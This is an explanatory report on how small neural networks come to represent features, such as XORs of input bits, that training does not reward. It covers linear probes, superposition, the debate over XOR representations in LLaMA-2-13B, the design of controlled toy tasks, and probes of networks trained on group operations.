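# Detecting features that small neural networks compute without being trained to

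## What is an unrewarded feature, and what counts as detecting one?

A neural network learns a task by adjusting its weights, a large set of internal numbers, until its errors on training examples are small. An unrewarded feature is a property of the input that the network's internal activity comes to represent during this process, even though representing it does nothing to reduce the errors. The usual example is the exclusive-or (XOR) of two inputs, which is true when exactly one of them is on. A network trained only to report the state of each of two switches doesn't need to compute their XOR, but may represent it anyway. Most experiments on unrewarded features use tiny networks and artificial tasks, so that the experimenter can work out exactly what the task requires.

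### Networks, activations and features

The simplest network in this work takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b (the biases) and sets every negative result to zero. In symbols, h = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0. Each entry of h is the output of one neuron. A second matrix turns h into the network's answer. *Compressed Computation* (2025) applies a network of this form to lists of zeros and ones, and calls the two stages the compute layer and the readout layer. Everything below depends on the ReLU because it is the only nonlinear step. Grosse and Ba note in their university lecture *Multilayer Perceptrons* that any stack of purely linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer.

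The training loss measures how far the network's answers are from the correct ones, for instance by the squared difference, and training repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower it.

The other network that recurs in these experiments is a small transformer, the design behind today's language models. It reads a sequence of symbols, called tokens, and predicts the next one at each position. It keeps a vector at each position, called the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and small networks like the one above do further computation within a position. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, train transformers of this kind with as few as two layers.

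For any given input, a network's activations are the vector of numbers in h, or in the residual stream at some layer and position. A feature is a property of the input, such as "bit 3 is on", that may be readable from that vector. The word has no settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions: any function of the input, a property that humans find intelligible, and a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They leaned towards the last. A search for unrewarded features has to start from the first definition, because nothing in training favours dedicating a neuron to a property such as the XOR of two arbitrary bits.

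Elhage and colleagues also treat each feature as a direction in the space of activations. The activation vector is the sum of these directions, each scaled by the value of its feature. This describes many features but not all. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists exceptions, such as days of the week, which some language models represent as points around a circle.

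### Linear probes

If a feature has a direction, a linear probe should find it. The probe takes a weighted sum of the activations, w·h + c, and predicts "on" when the sum is positive. The experimenter fits w and c on examples with known labels and leaves the network unchanged. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes under that name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a model. Throughout this report, a network "linearly represents" a feature when an accurate linear probe for that feature exists, even if the network does nothing with it.

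The probe is restricted to weighted sums because a more powerful probe, with neurons of its own, could compute the XOR of a and b itself. Its success then wouldn't show that the network had computed the XOR.

### Superposition and interference

Features stored along perpendicular directions don't interfere with each other, but a space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them, with a ReLU at the output. What it learned depended on how sparse the features were, meaning how often each one was zero. With dense features, the network kept only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was zero 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, pointing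 to the corners of a pentagon. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, along directions that partly overlap.

The drawback of superposition is interference, the error that one active feature causes in the readout of another. Suppose all the arrows in the pentagon have length 1. When one feature is active, its own readout is 1, its two neighbours, 72 degrees away, each have a readout of 0.31, and the two far corners each have −0.81. The output ReLU removes the negative values and a bias of −0.31 removes the small positive ones, so the network recovers the right feature, somewhat weakened. When two features that are not neighbours are active, each has a readout of only 0.19, while the inactive feature between them has 0.62. After the bias and the ReLU, only the inactive feature has a positive output. Superposition helps only when features are sparse, because sparse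 inputs make such collisions rare.

Overlap between features can also give a linear probe a low score when the information is present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two independent on-off features share one dimension as h = f₁ − f₂. A probe with a ReLU gets both features right except when both are on, so its errors approach zero as the features become rarer. The best linear probe explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A low score on a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent.

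### Why XOR is the test case

Take two features a and b, each 0 or 1, and suppose the activations contain a direction for each.

| a | b | a + b | a AND b | a OR b | a XOR b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A probe for AND can add the readings of a and b and output "on" when the total exceeds 1.5. A probe for OR can do the same with a threshold of 0.5. A probe that can read a and b can therefore detect AND and OR even if the network computes neither. XOR is on only when the total is 1, and off when it is 0 or 2, so no single threshold on the total can detect it.

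No linear probe on a and b can compute XOR. The four inputs form the corners of a square, with the two where XOR is true, (0,1) and (1,0), at opposite ends of one diagonal and the two where it is false on the other. Both diagonals have the same midpoint, (½, ½), and a linear probe's score at a midpoint is the average of its scores at the two ends. A probe that classified all four corners correctly would therefore have to give the centre both a positive score and a negative one, which is impossible. Grosse and Ba give essentially this proof. Of the sixteen possible true-or-false functions of two bits, only XOR and its negation cannot be computed by a linear probe. A linear probe can get at most three of the four corners right, for instance by computing OR, so the baseline accuracy on evenly mixed inputs is 75 per cent rather than the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

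Linear layers cannot help, since they send midpoints to midpoints. A single ReLU can. The neuron ReLU(a + b − 1) outputs 1 when both bits are on and 0 otherwise, and

a XOR b = a + b − 2 · ReLU(a + b − 1),

which is a weighted sum that a linear probe can find. Grosse and Ba make the same repair by adding the product of the two bits as a third coordinate. The example already hints at how an XOR could arrive without anyone asking for it: a neuron that training shaped to detect "both on" makes XOR readable too, provided a and b are still readable beside it.

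A readable XOR is thus evidence of a nonlinear computation somewhere between the inputs and the probe, while a readable AND or OR is not, at least when "readable" means that a threshold separates the cases. This made XOR the standard test feature. The inference depends on the input representing a and b along separate directions. If the input instead uses a separate token for each of the four combinations, each with its own unrelated vector, XOR is typically readable before the network has computed anything.

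The geometry also explains a well-known puzzle about a transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, which was trained on records of the board game Othello. As Lee and colleagues recount, linear probes for whether a stone was black or white scored only 62 to 75 per cent, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move scored 99 per cent. Colour is the XOR of ownership and whose turn it is, up to a swap of labels, so a trained network does not automatically make every XOR readable by a linear probe.

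### Present, readable, computed, used

When a probe for a XOR b succeeds, the claim that "the network knows the XOR" can mean four different things.

It may mean that the input contains the information. This is close to trivial, because a and b together determine their XOR. Alain and Bengio also point out that "new information is never added as we propagate forward in a model."

Saying that a network computes a feature may mean that the information is linearly readable inside it. Linear readability can improve with depth, even though the amount of information cannot increase. In a 50-layer image classifier, Alain and Bengio found that the error of linear probes for the image's class fell from 99 per cent at the input to 31 per cent near the output. Probes measure this readability, but *Representation in large language models* (2025) repeats a caution from earlier critics that a probe may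 be detecting some other property that correlates with the target in the data. In artificial tasks, the experimenter can remove such correlations by drawing the bits independently.

A stronger reading is that the network computed the feature, meaning that its nonlinear steps made the feature readable when it was not readable before. The natural evidence for this is a probe that fails on the input and succeeds after a layer. Layers with random weights can also make a feature easier to read, so this evidence does not show that training produced the computation. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that the layers cut probe error from 8 to 2 per cent before any training, and that most of the gain came at the first ReLU. Crediting training therefore requires a comparison with an untrained copy of the network.

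Finally, it may mean that the network uses the feature, so that later computation depends on it. A linearly readable feature is available for use, because each neuron in the next layer begins by taking a weighted sum, just as the probe does. But the network may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions "leftover" information from earlier processing that nothing downstream uses.

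In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed that probes can recover a feature from a network even when its training task did not require that feature. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences whose main verb was in the past tense, so that tense could not help. Probes then recovered tense from new sentences almost as well as they did from networks trained on mixed tenses. For one design, accuracy was 82.8 per cent against 82.9, where guessing gives 50. Much of this accuracy came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. When the researchers trained the same design on the ordinary data from random word vectors instead, probe accuracy for tense dropped from 82 to 61 per cent. Their probes had a hidden layer of 200 units, so the figures measure recoverable information more than linear readability.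 Such a probe would be useless for XOR, for the reason given above.

To show that a network uses a feature, someone has to change or delete that feature and see whether the output changes. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-step scale, where a successful probe ranks near the bottom and a claim that the feature has a causal role requires this kind of intervention.

### What "unrewarded" means

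Reward here means only the training loss. A feature is unrewarded if computing it does not lower that loss, directly or indirectly. So some network must reach the lowest possible loss without the feature. Rofin and colleagues use much the same criterion for next-token prediction. They call a feature useless if some optimal predictor does not compute it.

A task can fail this condition by accident. Suppose a network is trained to output the AND and the OR of two bits, a and b, as numbers. XOR is not a target, but it equals OR minus AND, so a linear probe will read it exactly from the output of any perfect network. If the targets are only a and b, a network that passes the two numbers through unchanged is perfect, and a linear probe cannot read XOR from it.

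This condition is necessary but not sufficient. A feature that an ideal network could do without may still help the network being studied, for example when a transformer computes something at one position because a later position will use it.

Researchers have three main ways to look for unrewarded features. First, they can train a network on a task in which computing the feature does not improve performance, then probe the network for it. Second, they can write the weights by hand, so that training cannot have produced the feature. These weights often implement a circuit like the "universal AND" of *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), in which one layer computes the AND of every pair of input bits. Third, they can remove (ablate) the neurons, attention heads or directions that carry a basic feature such as *a*, then probe for what remains of a derived feature such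 as *a* XOR *b*.

The results are relevant to two habits in interpretability research, the effort to explain networks from their internals. The first is explaining a feature by its usefulness. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, a feature gets a direction when its benefit to the loss outweighs the interference it causes, and Rofin and colleagues describe most earlier work on transformers as "teleological" in this sense. An unrewarded feature has no such benefit, so it needs a different explanation. The second habit is assuming that a successful probe shows what the network has learned to track. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, observe that earlier probing studies tended to stop after showing that information was recoverable, without showing that the model used it. That gap became harder to ignore after linear probes on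 a large language model found XORs of features that had no evident connection with each other.

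## What observation prompted the search?

Interest in unrewarded features grew out of an argument about large language models in the last weeks of 2023. Researchers at Google DeepMind had reported an experiment whose result seemed to imply that a model represented an XOR that served no purpose. Sam Marks, who had recently studied how language models represent truth, found this hard to believe and ran experiments to refute it, but the results supported it.

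### The banana and the shed

The DeepMind experiment tested contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for finding what a language model treats as true without any labelled examples. For a film review, CCS makes two copies of a prompt, one stating that the review is positive and the other that it is negative, and records the model's activations on both. It then fits a linear probe to give the two copies confident, opposite answers. The inventors of CCS expected few features other than truth to meet these conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the review meets them equally well. They then added "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, and took activations from the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. Many of the CCS probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the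 added word, while accuracy on review sentiment fell to chance.

Because CCS requires opposite answers for the two copies of a prompt, a probe that sorts prompts by the added word has to output "on" for the positive copy of a shed prompt and the negative copy of a banana prompt, and "off" for the other two combinations. It therefore has to read the XOR of the added word and the stated sentiment (or its negation). CCS subtracts the average activation of the positive copies from each positive copy's activation, and does the same for the negative copies, but this removes only the stated sentiment and leaves any XOR in place.

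Marks questioned this in an online discussion of the paper. Rohin Shah, one of its authors, answered that the model did represent the XOR linearly and that unpublished plots of the activations showed it. He suggested that computing the XOR by default might be useful because, with separate directions for a, b and a XOR b, later layers can obtain any true-or-false function of the two bits by a weighted sum. Shah claimed that the XOR was linearly represented only in this case, but guessed that the pattern would recur elsewhere. Marks set out to test a much stronger version, which he called "representation of arbitrary XORs": whenever a language model linearly represents two features, it also linearly represents their XOR, even when there is no reason for it to.

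### Marks's experiments

Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, published the results on 3 January 2024. The model was LLaMA-2-13B, with 13 billion parameters, and the sentences came from Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*. One set contains about 1,500 statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", some true and some false. A second set contains the same statements with "not" inserted. Marks put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the others. Every sentence then had three features:

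- has_alice, true if the sentence starts with "Alice:";
- has_not, true if it contains "not";
- label, true if the statement is true.

He recorded the residual stream at layer 14 at the last token, which was always a full stop. He chose that position because Marks and Tegmark had found in the earlier study that copying end-of-sentence activations from a true statement into the processing of a false one shifted the model's answer towards "true". He fitted linear probes on 80 per cent of the sentences and tested them on the rest.

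The XOR probes had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, whereas a probe that could read only the two basic features would get 75 per cent. Marks got the same result when he put the names at the end of the sentence and read the activations there, and again when he used random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

Some of these XORs are more surprising than others. The XOR of has_not and label is true exactly when the named city is in the named country, whatever the sentence asserts. Training probably rewards a model for tracking this, because it helps predict the next word. Marks and Tegmark found that the probability LLaMA-2-70B gave to a statement correlated with its truth at 0.85 for the plain sentences and at −0.63 for the negated ones, because "Paris is not in" still makes "France" a likely next word. Marks instead based his argument on has_alice XOR has_not,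 which has no natural meaning or apparent use.

In another variant, he centred the negated and plain sentences separately, subtracting each set's average activation from the activations in that set. Both sets then had the same mean, so no linear probe could read has_not with good accuracy. Probes could still read has_alice XOR has_not, and has_not XOR label, so they could not have been reading has_not and combining it with something else. This closely resembles the situation in the banana experiment.

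Marks also used principal component analysis to see how prominent the XOR was. This method finds the direction along which activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary next most, and so on. The first component showed has_not and the third showed has_alice, but their XOR began to appear only from about the sixth. The XOR was easy for a probe to find but had low salience, meaning that the activations varied little along its direction.

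### Weaker results in other models

A commenter on the post tried to reproduce the result with a different, unnamed language model. The commenter put "Alice" or "Bob" in front of Amazon product reviews and looked for the XOR of the name and the review's sentiment. Probes scored above 90 per cent on each of the two features, but at most 75 per cent on the XOR, depending on the layer. A probe for OR would also score 75 per cent on the XOR, so there was no sign that the model computed it. The commenter had low confidence in the result, and both the model and the data differed from those Marks used. Product reviews are longer and more varied than sentences about cities, and sentiment is harder to identify from a single word than negation is. Another commenter predicted that models would form XORs mainly among their most salient features, such as which words occur in the text. That would explain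 both results, but nobody in the discussion tested it.

A participant also reported that in Pythia-70m, a language model with about 70 million parameters, probes for an XOR exceeded 75 per cent accuracy only at the last layer and only at training step 16,000. Together, these reports make "arbitrary" hard to defend as a description of what models represent. They do not contradict the result on LLaMA-2-13B, where probe accuracy was far higher than the basic features could explain.

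### Why arbitrary XORs should break linear probes

Marks had expected to find no XORs because of an argument about how probes behave on new data. Suppose each feature is +1 when true and −1 when false, and that a, b and a XOR b are equally salient and have perpendicular directions, v_a, v_b and v_(a XOR b). If a probe for a is trained only on examples where b is false, a XOR b always equals a in its training data, so the examples with a true differ from those with a false along both v_a and v_(a XOR b). The probe learns the sum, v_a + v_(a XOR b), and scores these examples +2 when a is true and −2 when it is false.

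When b is true, a XOR b is the opposite of a, so the two parts of the score cancel. Every example then scores 0, and the probe is right half the time. The same would happen for any b that the model represents and that differs between training and test data, such as whether a review is about a film or a kettle. Linear probes should therefore fail after almost any change of data.

In practice they often survive such changes. Marks's probe for label, trained on sentences starting with "Alice:", worked well on those starting with "Bob:", though it transferred much less well from plain to negated sentences. Marks therefore had an argument that XORs ruin generalisation, but also evidence that the XORs exist and that generalisation is often fine.

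The argument's weak point is its assumption that the two directions are equally salient. If the activations vary r times as much along the XOR direction as along v_a, the probe weights v_a and the XOR direction in the ratio 1 to r. It then scores an example with a on as 1 + r² in training and 1 − r² after b flips.

| Salience of the XOR relative to a | Score in training | Score after b flips | Accuracy after b flips |
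|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | perfect |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 | perfect, with a smaller margin |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | chance |
| 2 | 5 | −3 | every answer wrong |

Shah replied to Marks that a basic feature twice as salient as the XOR still outweighs it, so the probe gives the right answers but with less confidence, as the second row shows. The table leaves out noise, which would cause some errors when the margin is smaller. Marks accepted that low salience reduces the problem but thought the problem remained.

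Fitting a probe also favours the basic feature because researchers usually penalise large weights, and the basic feature can be read with smaller ones. In the small trained network of *Compressed Computation*, the largest weight for reading a basic feature (one input bit) from the groups of neurons was 4, and the largest for reading an XOR was about 13.

Later work on truth and negation bears out the argument for one XOR. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, modelled the activations for a statement as

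activation = topic average + τ · t_G + τp · t_P,

where τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. The product τp is exactly has_not XOR label in this coding. They found the same two-direction structure in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B. A probe trained on plain statements alone learns a mixture of t_G and t_P, as Marks's argument predicts, and does not separate true from false negated statements accurately.

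The last row of the table also has a counterpart in a real model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) tracks the XOR direction and the general truth direction through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, the XOR direction accounted for about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and the general direction for about 0.1. Probes trained on plain statements at layers 4 to 10 ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards. At layer 12, each direction accounted for about 0.33. By the middle layers the general direction dominated, and the probes transferred well. This is good evidence that a salient XOR can make a probe fail. It provides little evidence about XORs that have no use, because next-word prediction probably rewards this one.

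### How many XORs would there be?

If the strong claim holds for all features, it also holds for XORs. A model that represents a, b and c would then represent b XOR c, and therefore a XOR (b XOR c). Each non-empty subset of N features has its own XOR, so there would be about 2^N of them. With 100 features that is roughly 10^30, far more than could be linearly readable from the 5,120 dimensions of LLaMA-2-13B's residual stream.

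Marks saw two ways to resolve this. Either the XORs are by-products that take up no extra capacity, or the model forms XORs of pairs but not of larger groups, which for 100 features would mean at most 4,950 XORs. Shah leaned towards the second and proposed a "decay postulate": an XOR that arises by accident gets weaker as it involves more basic features. Decay would also explain why basic features are more salient than their XORs. But nobody in the exchange measured decay, and the experiments Marks described covered only XORs of two features.

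Marks and Shah also disagreed about how new the danger was. Shah considered it a familiar case of spurious correlation, since a and a XOR b are perfectly correlated in the training data when b never changes. Marks agreed but thought the number of possible correlations made a practical difference, because a researcher can balance a dataset for a handful of suspect features but not for every true-or-false function of the model's features. For instance, a probe might classify a review's stated sentiment as correct or incorrect by using the XOR of "contains *great*" and "contains *positive*", which requires no understanding of the review. Marks suspected that such shortcuts explained why CCS had appeared to work on fairly small models.

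### Rival explanations

Shah sorted the proposed explanations into incidental ones, in which the XOR is a by-product of other computation, and utility ones, in which training favours the XOR because it helps lower the loss somewhere.

**Chance in high dimensions.** A network passes its inputs through many nonlinear layers into a space with thousands of dimensions, so some direction might separate the XOR by luck. Marks tested this by shuffling the weights within each parameter matrix of LLaMA-2-13B, which destroys what the model learned but keeps the overall statistics of the weights. Probes could still read has_alice and has_not, but did no better than 75 per cent on their XOR. Marks concluded that chance was not the explanation. (Some probes on the shuffled model scored below 50 per cent, which Marks put down to the way he had split a small dataset.)

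Two commenters objected to this conclusion. Fabien Roger fed artificial vectors of +1s and −1s through ten randomly initialised ReLU layers with skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output as in a transformer. The XOR was readable when the input contained many copies of each feature, but not when it contained only one. Transformers do store features redundantly, though Roger was unsure whether they do so enough to produce this effect. Another commenter objected that a shuffled network lacks the general-purpose representations that training builds, and that these might be the source of the XOR. If so, the shuffled model shows only that the XOR depends on training, and the XOR could still be a by-product.

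**Many useful features may each correlate slightly with the XOR.** "First name Michael" and "last name Jordan" together pick out a particular person, so a model has reason to compute their AND, which also makes their XOR readable. "Alice" and "not" have no such joint meaning. But a large model computes many features, and some may happen to correlate with "Alice and not" more than with either word alone. A probe could add up these weak signals. Marks gave this explanation the most weight, though without much enthusiasm. To reach nearly perfect accuracy, a probe would need either many such features or a few with very little noise, and he found both surprising for two arbitrary words.

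A commenter called Hoagy suggested **interference** between features as an explanation. The model would compute each basic feature slightly differently depending on whether the other is on, without ever computing the XOR as such. This could happen in attention heads, because each head has a fixed amount of attention to distribute over earlier tokens. If the same head fetches information about both "Alice" and "not", the presence of "not" leaves less attention for "Alice", and the head writes a weaker signal for the name. Heads that fetch only the name are unaffected, so the total signal for "Alice" changes direction a little when "not" is present. Hoagy expected something similar in neurons that respond to both features, since one feature may already have pushed them close to saturation.

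A small change is enough because of the geometry. Suppose that replacing "Bob" with "Alice" shifts the activations by a vector d₀ in plain sentences and d₁ in negated ones. In the centred data, ignoring noise, a linear probe can read the XOR if some direction has a positive overlap with d₀ and a negative overlap with d₁. Such a direction exists unless d₀ and d₁ point in exactly the same direction. This explanation has an advantage over the previous one because it doesn't require a dedicated mechanism for computing the XOR or features that happen to be correlated in the right way. But the shuffled model is harder to explain this way. Neurons with random weights also respond to mixtures of features, but the probe couldn't read any XOR there, so the interference that training produces would have to be stronger or more regular.

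**XORs computed early in case they are needed.** Marks also imagined a model whose first few layers compute XORs indiscriminately, while later layers compute new features only for a reason. The commenter Gwern found this plausible, because the early layers of a transformer have little information about what the text will require. They might compute many combinations, from which later layers pick the useful ones. On this account, the typical XOR goes unused, but computing many of them lowers the loss. Gwern predicted that XORs without a clear use should disappear as the loss approaches its minimum, and that deleting them should make a model worse at learning new tasks. Marks pointed out that the account covers XORs of words in the text, but not the XOR of has_alice and label, because a model has to work out whether a statement is true before it can combine that with anything.

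A more general problem with the utility explanations was deciding which features are useless. Shah noted that a model might handle negation by combining other features with has_not, in which case has_alice XOR has_not would come from a useful general method. Marks replied with has_true XOR has_banana, whose benefit is much harder to imagine. But neither could settle whether such features are useless to a model trained on a large part of the internet, because nobody can list everything that helps predict the next word of such text.

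### Three tests on small networks

When Marks asked how to test the interference hypothesis, Hoagy proposed using networks small enough to remove this uncertainty. The proposal named what are now the three main methods: training on a task that gives no reason to learn the XORs, writing the weights by hand, and disabling the parts that compute a basic feature. The experimenter could also vary the number of features in the trained networks. If XORs come from interference, they should become more visible as the network has to fit more features into the same space.

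Hoagy had less confidence in disabling neurons or attention heads, either by setting them to zero or by replacing their output with something uninformative. Disabling too much could destroy an XOR that the network computes for its own sake, and disabling too little could leave enough of *a* to produce a misleading success.

Hoagy also predicted that if the signal for a is nearly the same whether b is on or off, a probe can separate the two values of the XOR only by a small margin. For example, if d₀ and d₁ have equal length and are 10 degrees apart, the best margin for the XOR is about 9 per cent of the margin for a. The low position of the XOR among Marks's principal components fits this prediction. But Hoagy did not regard a small margin as strong evidence for interference, because a model that had learned to compute XORs would probably also represent them with smaller margins than its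 basic features.

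## How do you design a task in which a feature earns nothing?

The hard part of Hoagy's first proposal is designing a task that doesn't reward the network for learning the XORs. Training can favour a feature that no output requires, and a probe can succeed even when the network hasn't computed the feature. A task has to meet five conditions to rule out these cases.

### The conditions

The candidate feature must be statistically independent of each target, meaning each quantity that the loss requires the network to output. Otherwise, a network that represents the target also partly represents the candidate. Suppose a and b are independent bits, each on half the time. Their XOR is independent of each bit, because it is on half the time whatever the value of that bit. It is not independent of their AND, because the XOR is always off when the AND is on. The XOR does depend on a and b together,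 but a linear probe can't use this. A candidate that is uncorrelated with each target is also uncorrelated with every weighted sum of targets, so a linear regression on perfect outputs explains none of its variance.

Some network must also reach the lowest possible loss without representing the candidate feature. The most convincing proof is to write down the weights of such a network. It has to be the same size as the trained one, because features may have to share neurons in a narrow network in ways that a wide one can avoid.

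The candidate feature must not be an intermediate step in an efficient solution. In binary addition, for instance, each digit of the sum can be computed by taking the XOR of the two digits above it, then the XOR of that result and the carry, so the first XOR is useful to a network that adds. A researcher also cannot conclude that a feature is useless just because the loss barely changed when it appeared. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) used linear probes to track such intermediate quantities in transformers learning tasks that included 16-bit addition and multiplication. The transformers learned some of these quantities while the loss was still falling slowly, before it dropped sharply.

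In a transformer, the task must also not require the candidate feature at any later position, because the loss at one position can shape what the network computes at an earlier one. Rofin and colleagues call this pre-caching. A network with one hidden layer and a linear readout avoids this problem and most of the previous one, because the only step after the hidden layer is a weighted sum.

Finally, the candidate must not already be a linear function of the input. If it is, a successful probe may show only that the network passed its input along.

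You can check all this with algorithmic tasks. Twenty bits have 1,048,576 combinations, so a computer can list every input, test a handwritten solution on all of them and calculate every correlation exactly. Nobody can do this for natural text, which is why Shah and Marks could not settle whether the XORs in LLaMA-2-13B were useful. Ravichander and colleagues also note that it is hard to isolate the abilities a real dataset requires.

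### A worked example

The following task is an illustration, not a published experiment. The input is 20 independent bits, x₁ to x₂₀, each on half the time.

| Role | Features |
|---|---|
| Rewarded basic features | x₁ to x₁₄ |
| Rewarded ANDs | pairs (1,2), (3,4), (5,6), (7,8), (9,10), (11,12) |
| Positive control: a rewarded XOR | pair (13,14) |
| Candidate XORs of rewarded bits | pairs (2,3), (4,5), (6,7), (8,9), (10,11), (12,1) |
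| Candidate XORs of ignored bits | pairs (15,16), (17,18), (19,20) |
| Negative control | a coin toss attached to each input |

The network has one layer of ReLU neurons and a linear readout with 21 outputs: 14 bits, six ANDs and one XOR. Training minimises the squared error, because if each output only had to fall on the right side of a threshold, the network could produce each AND from a + b with no nonlinear computation.

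None of the candidate pairs has a rewarded AND, because rewarding the AND of two rewarded bits amounts to rewarding their XOR.

A network of 21 neurons with weights set by hand can produce every target with zero error. It has a neuron ReLU(xᵢ) for each of the 14 rewarded bits, and a neuron ReLU(xᵢ + xⱼ − 1) for each of the six AND pairs and for the pair (13,14). The rewarded XOR is x₁₃ + x₁₄ minus twice the (13,14) neuron. A linear regression on the 21 neurons explains none of the variance of any candidate XOR.

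A network with fewer than 21 neurons cannot be perfect, because none of the 21 targets is a weighted sum of the others. A perfect network with exactly 21 neurons cannot linearly represent a candidate XOR. Its readout turns 21 neurons into 21 independent targets, so the readout can be inverted, and each neuron must be a weighted sum of the targets plus a constant. The candidates are uncorrelated with all such sums. Width 21 therefore provides a test of the experimental setup. If the network is perfect and a regression probe still finds a candidate, the experimenter has made a mistake. XORs can appear in wider networks without increasing the loss. For narrower networks, which solution is best is an open question.

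The positive control shows whether the probe can find an XOR that is known to be there. If the network performs well but the probe misses the XOR of x₁₃ and x₁₄, then failing to find the candidates is only weak evidence that the network doesn't compute them. The coin toss has no connection to the bits, so if a probe predicts it better than chance on new inputs, there is probably a leak between the probe's training and test data. The experimenter also needs an untrained copy of each network for comparison, because in *Compressed Computation* a readout could approximate the ANDs of pairs even when the first layer kept its random starting weights.

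### What to vary

The interference and utility explanations make different predictions about this task. The simplest utility account predicts no candidate XORs beyond those in the untrained copy, because they have no use in the task. The table therefore uses a version of the utility account in which a network learns to compute many XORs in case some prove useful.

| Change | Interference predicts | Utility predicts |
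|---|---|---|
| More rewarded features, same width | XORs become easier to read | XORs become harder to read, as spare capacity shrinks |
| More neurons | XORs fade once features can have their own neurons | XORs strengthen, as computing them becomes cheaper |
| Sparser inputs | XORs strengthen if the network shares neurons more | little change |
| More layers | XORs appear wherever features share neurons | XORs appear in early layers and fade later |

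Increasing the number of rewarded XORs would also help test whether the network has learned a general habit of computing XORs. If it has, candidate XORs should become more readable as training rewards more of the others.

Two things complicate some of these predictions. A wider network also has more random neurons, so we should measure its gain over an untrained network of the same width. Features may also keep sharing neurons when they no longer have to. The networks in *Compressed Computation* used every neuron for every output even when there were enough neurons to give each AND its own.

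The interference account needs sparse inputs, because networks may not compute in superposition without them. *Compressed Computation* found that, with 100 inputs, narrow networks in particular often output roughly 0.4(a + b) instead of the AND once about ten inputs were on at a time. But sparse bits are correlated with their XOR. If each bit is on 10 per cent of the time, the XOR has a correlation of 0.62 with each bit, and a regression on the bits alone explains 78 per cent of its variance. The experimenter can avoid this by probing for the product (a − 0.1)(b − 0.1), which is uncorrelated with every target in the table. A probe that can read a, b and this product can also read the XOR.

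Some evidence also counts against the first prediction of the interference account. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) trained recurrent networks, which process their input step by step, on varying numbers of tasks. With more tasks, a decoder fitted on three quadrants of the underlying space worked better on the fourth, where its median r² reached 0.96. The XOR of two features is not linearly readable when each feature has the same direction whatever the value of the other, so this result suggests that more tasks should make XORs weaker. The comparison is imperfect because these networks were given more tasks about the same few quantities, while Hoagy's prediction is about a network that has to fit in more quantities.

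### Networks trained on group operations

The most thorough search for concepts that small networks weren't trained to compute comes from mathematics. A group is a set with an associative operation that combines any two elements to give an element of the set. One element, the identity, leaves all others unchanged, and each element has an inverse. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the result of the operation and nothing else. They used addition on a clock with 64 to 512 hours, rearrangements of four to six objects, and the rotations and reflections of regular polygons. The networks were small transformers and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are stacks of ReLU layers. They wanted to know whether mathematicians could extract new concepts from such networks, and they looked for three familiar ones.

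Addition on a clock is commutative, meaning the order of the numbers doesn't matter. Researchers measured how often a network gave the same answer, right or wrong, to g₁ + g₂ and g₂ + g₁. A network that adds perfectly always does this, so they compared the rate with that for other pairs of equal sums. In five transformers trained on a 100-hour clock, agreement fell less for swapped pairs than for the others early in training, and it recovered faster. Activations were also more similar for swapped pairs. When the researchers withheld from training every sum containing a particular number, agreement on its swapped pairs stayed above the one in 100 expected from independent guesses, but did not recover as it had for familiar numbers. They considered each test weak evidence on its own and concluded that the networks learned some notion of commutativity, though not a robust one.

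The tests found no sign that the networks had learned the identity rule. Accuracy on pairs that included the identity rose at the same pace as overall accuracy, and no network could reliably combine the identity with an element missing from the training data, which is trivial for a person who knows the rule. The researchers suggest that the rule may cover too few cases for learning it to help much, since it applies to only 199 of the 10,000 pairs on a 100-hour clock. They also had no way of looking for the identity in the activations, so the networks may have represented it in a form that these tests missed.

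The third notion was the subgroup, a smaller set of elements in which combining any two gives another member of the set, such as the rotations of a polygon. Accuracy within subgroups also just followed overall accuracy. But linear probes could often detect whether both elements of a pair belonged to a given subgroup, substantially better than they could for random sets of the same size, especially in later layers. The results varied a lot between training runs. For rearrangements of five objects, probes failed on transformers that had learned the task within 20 to 50 passes through the data and succeeded on those that took more than 100.

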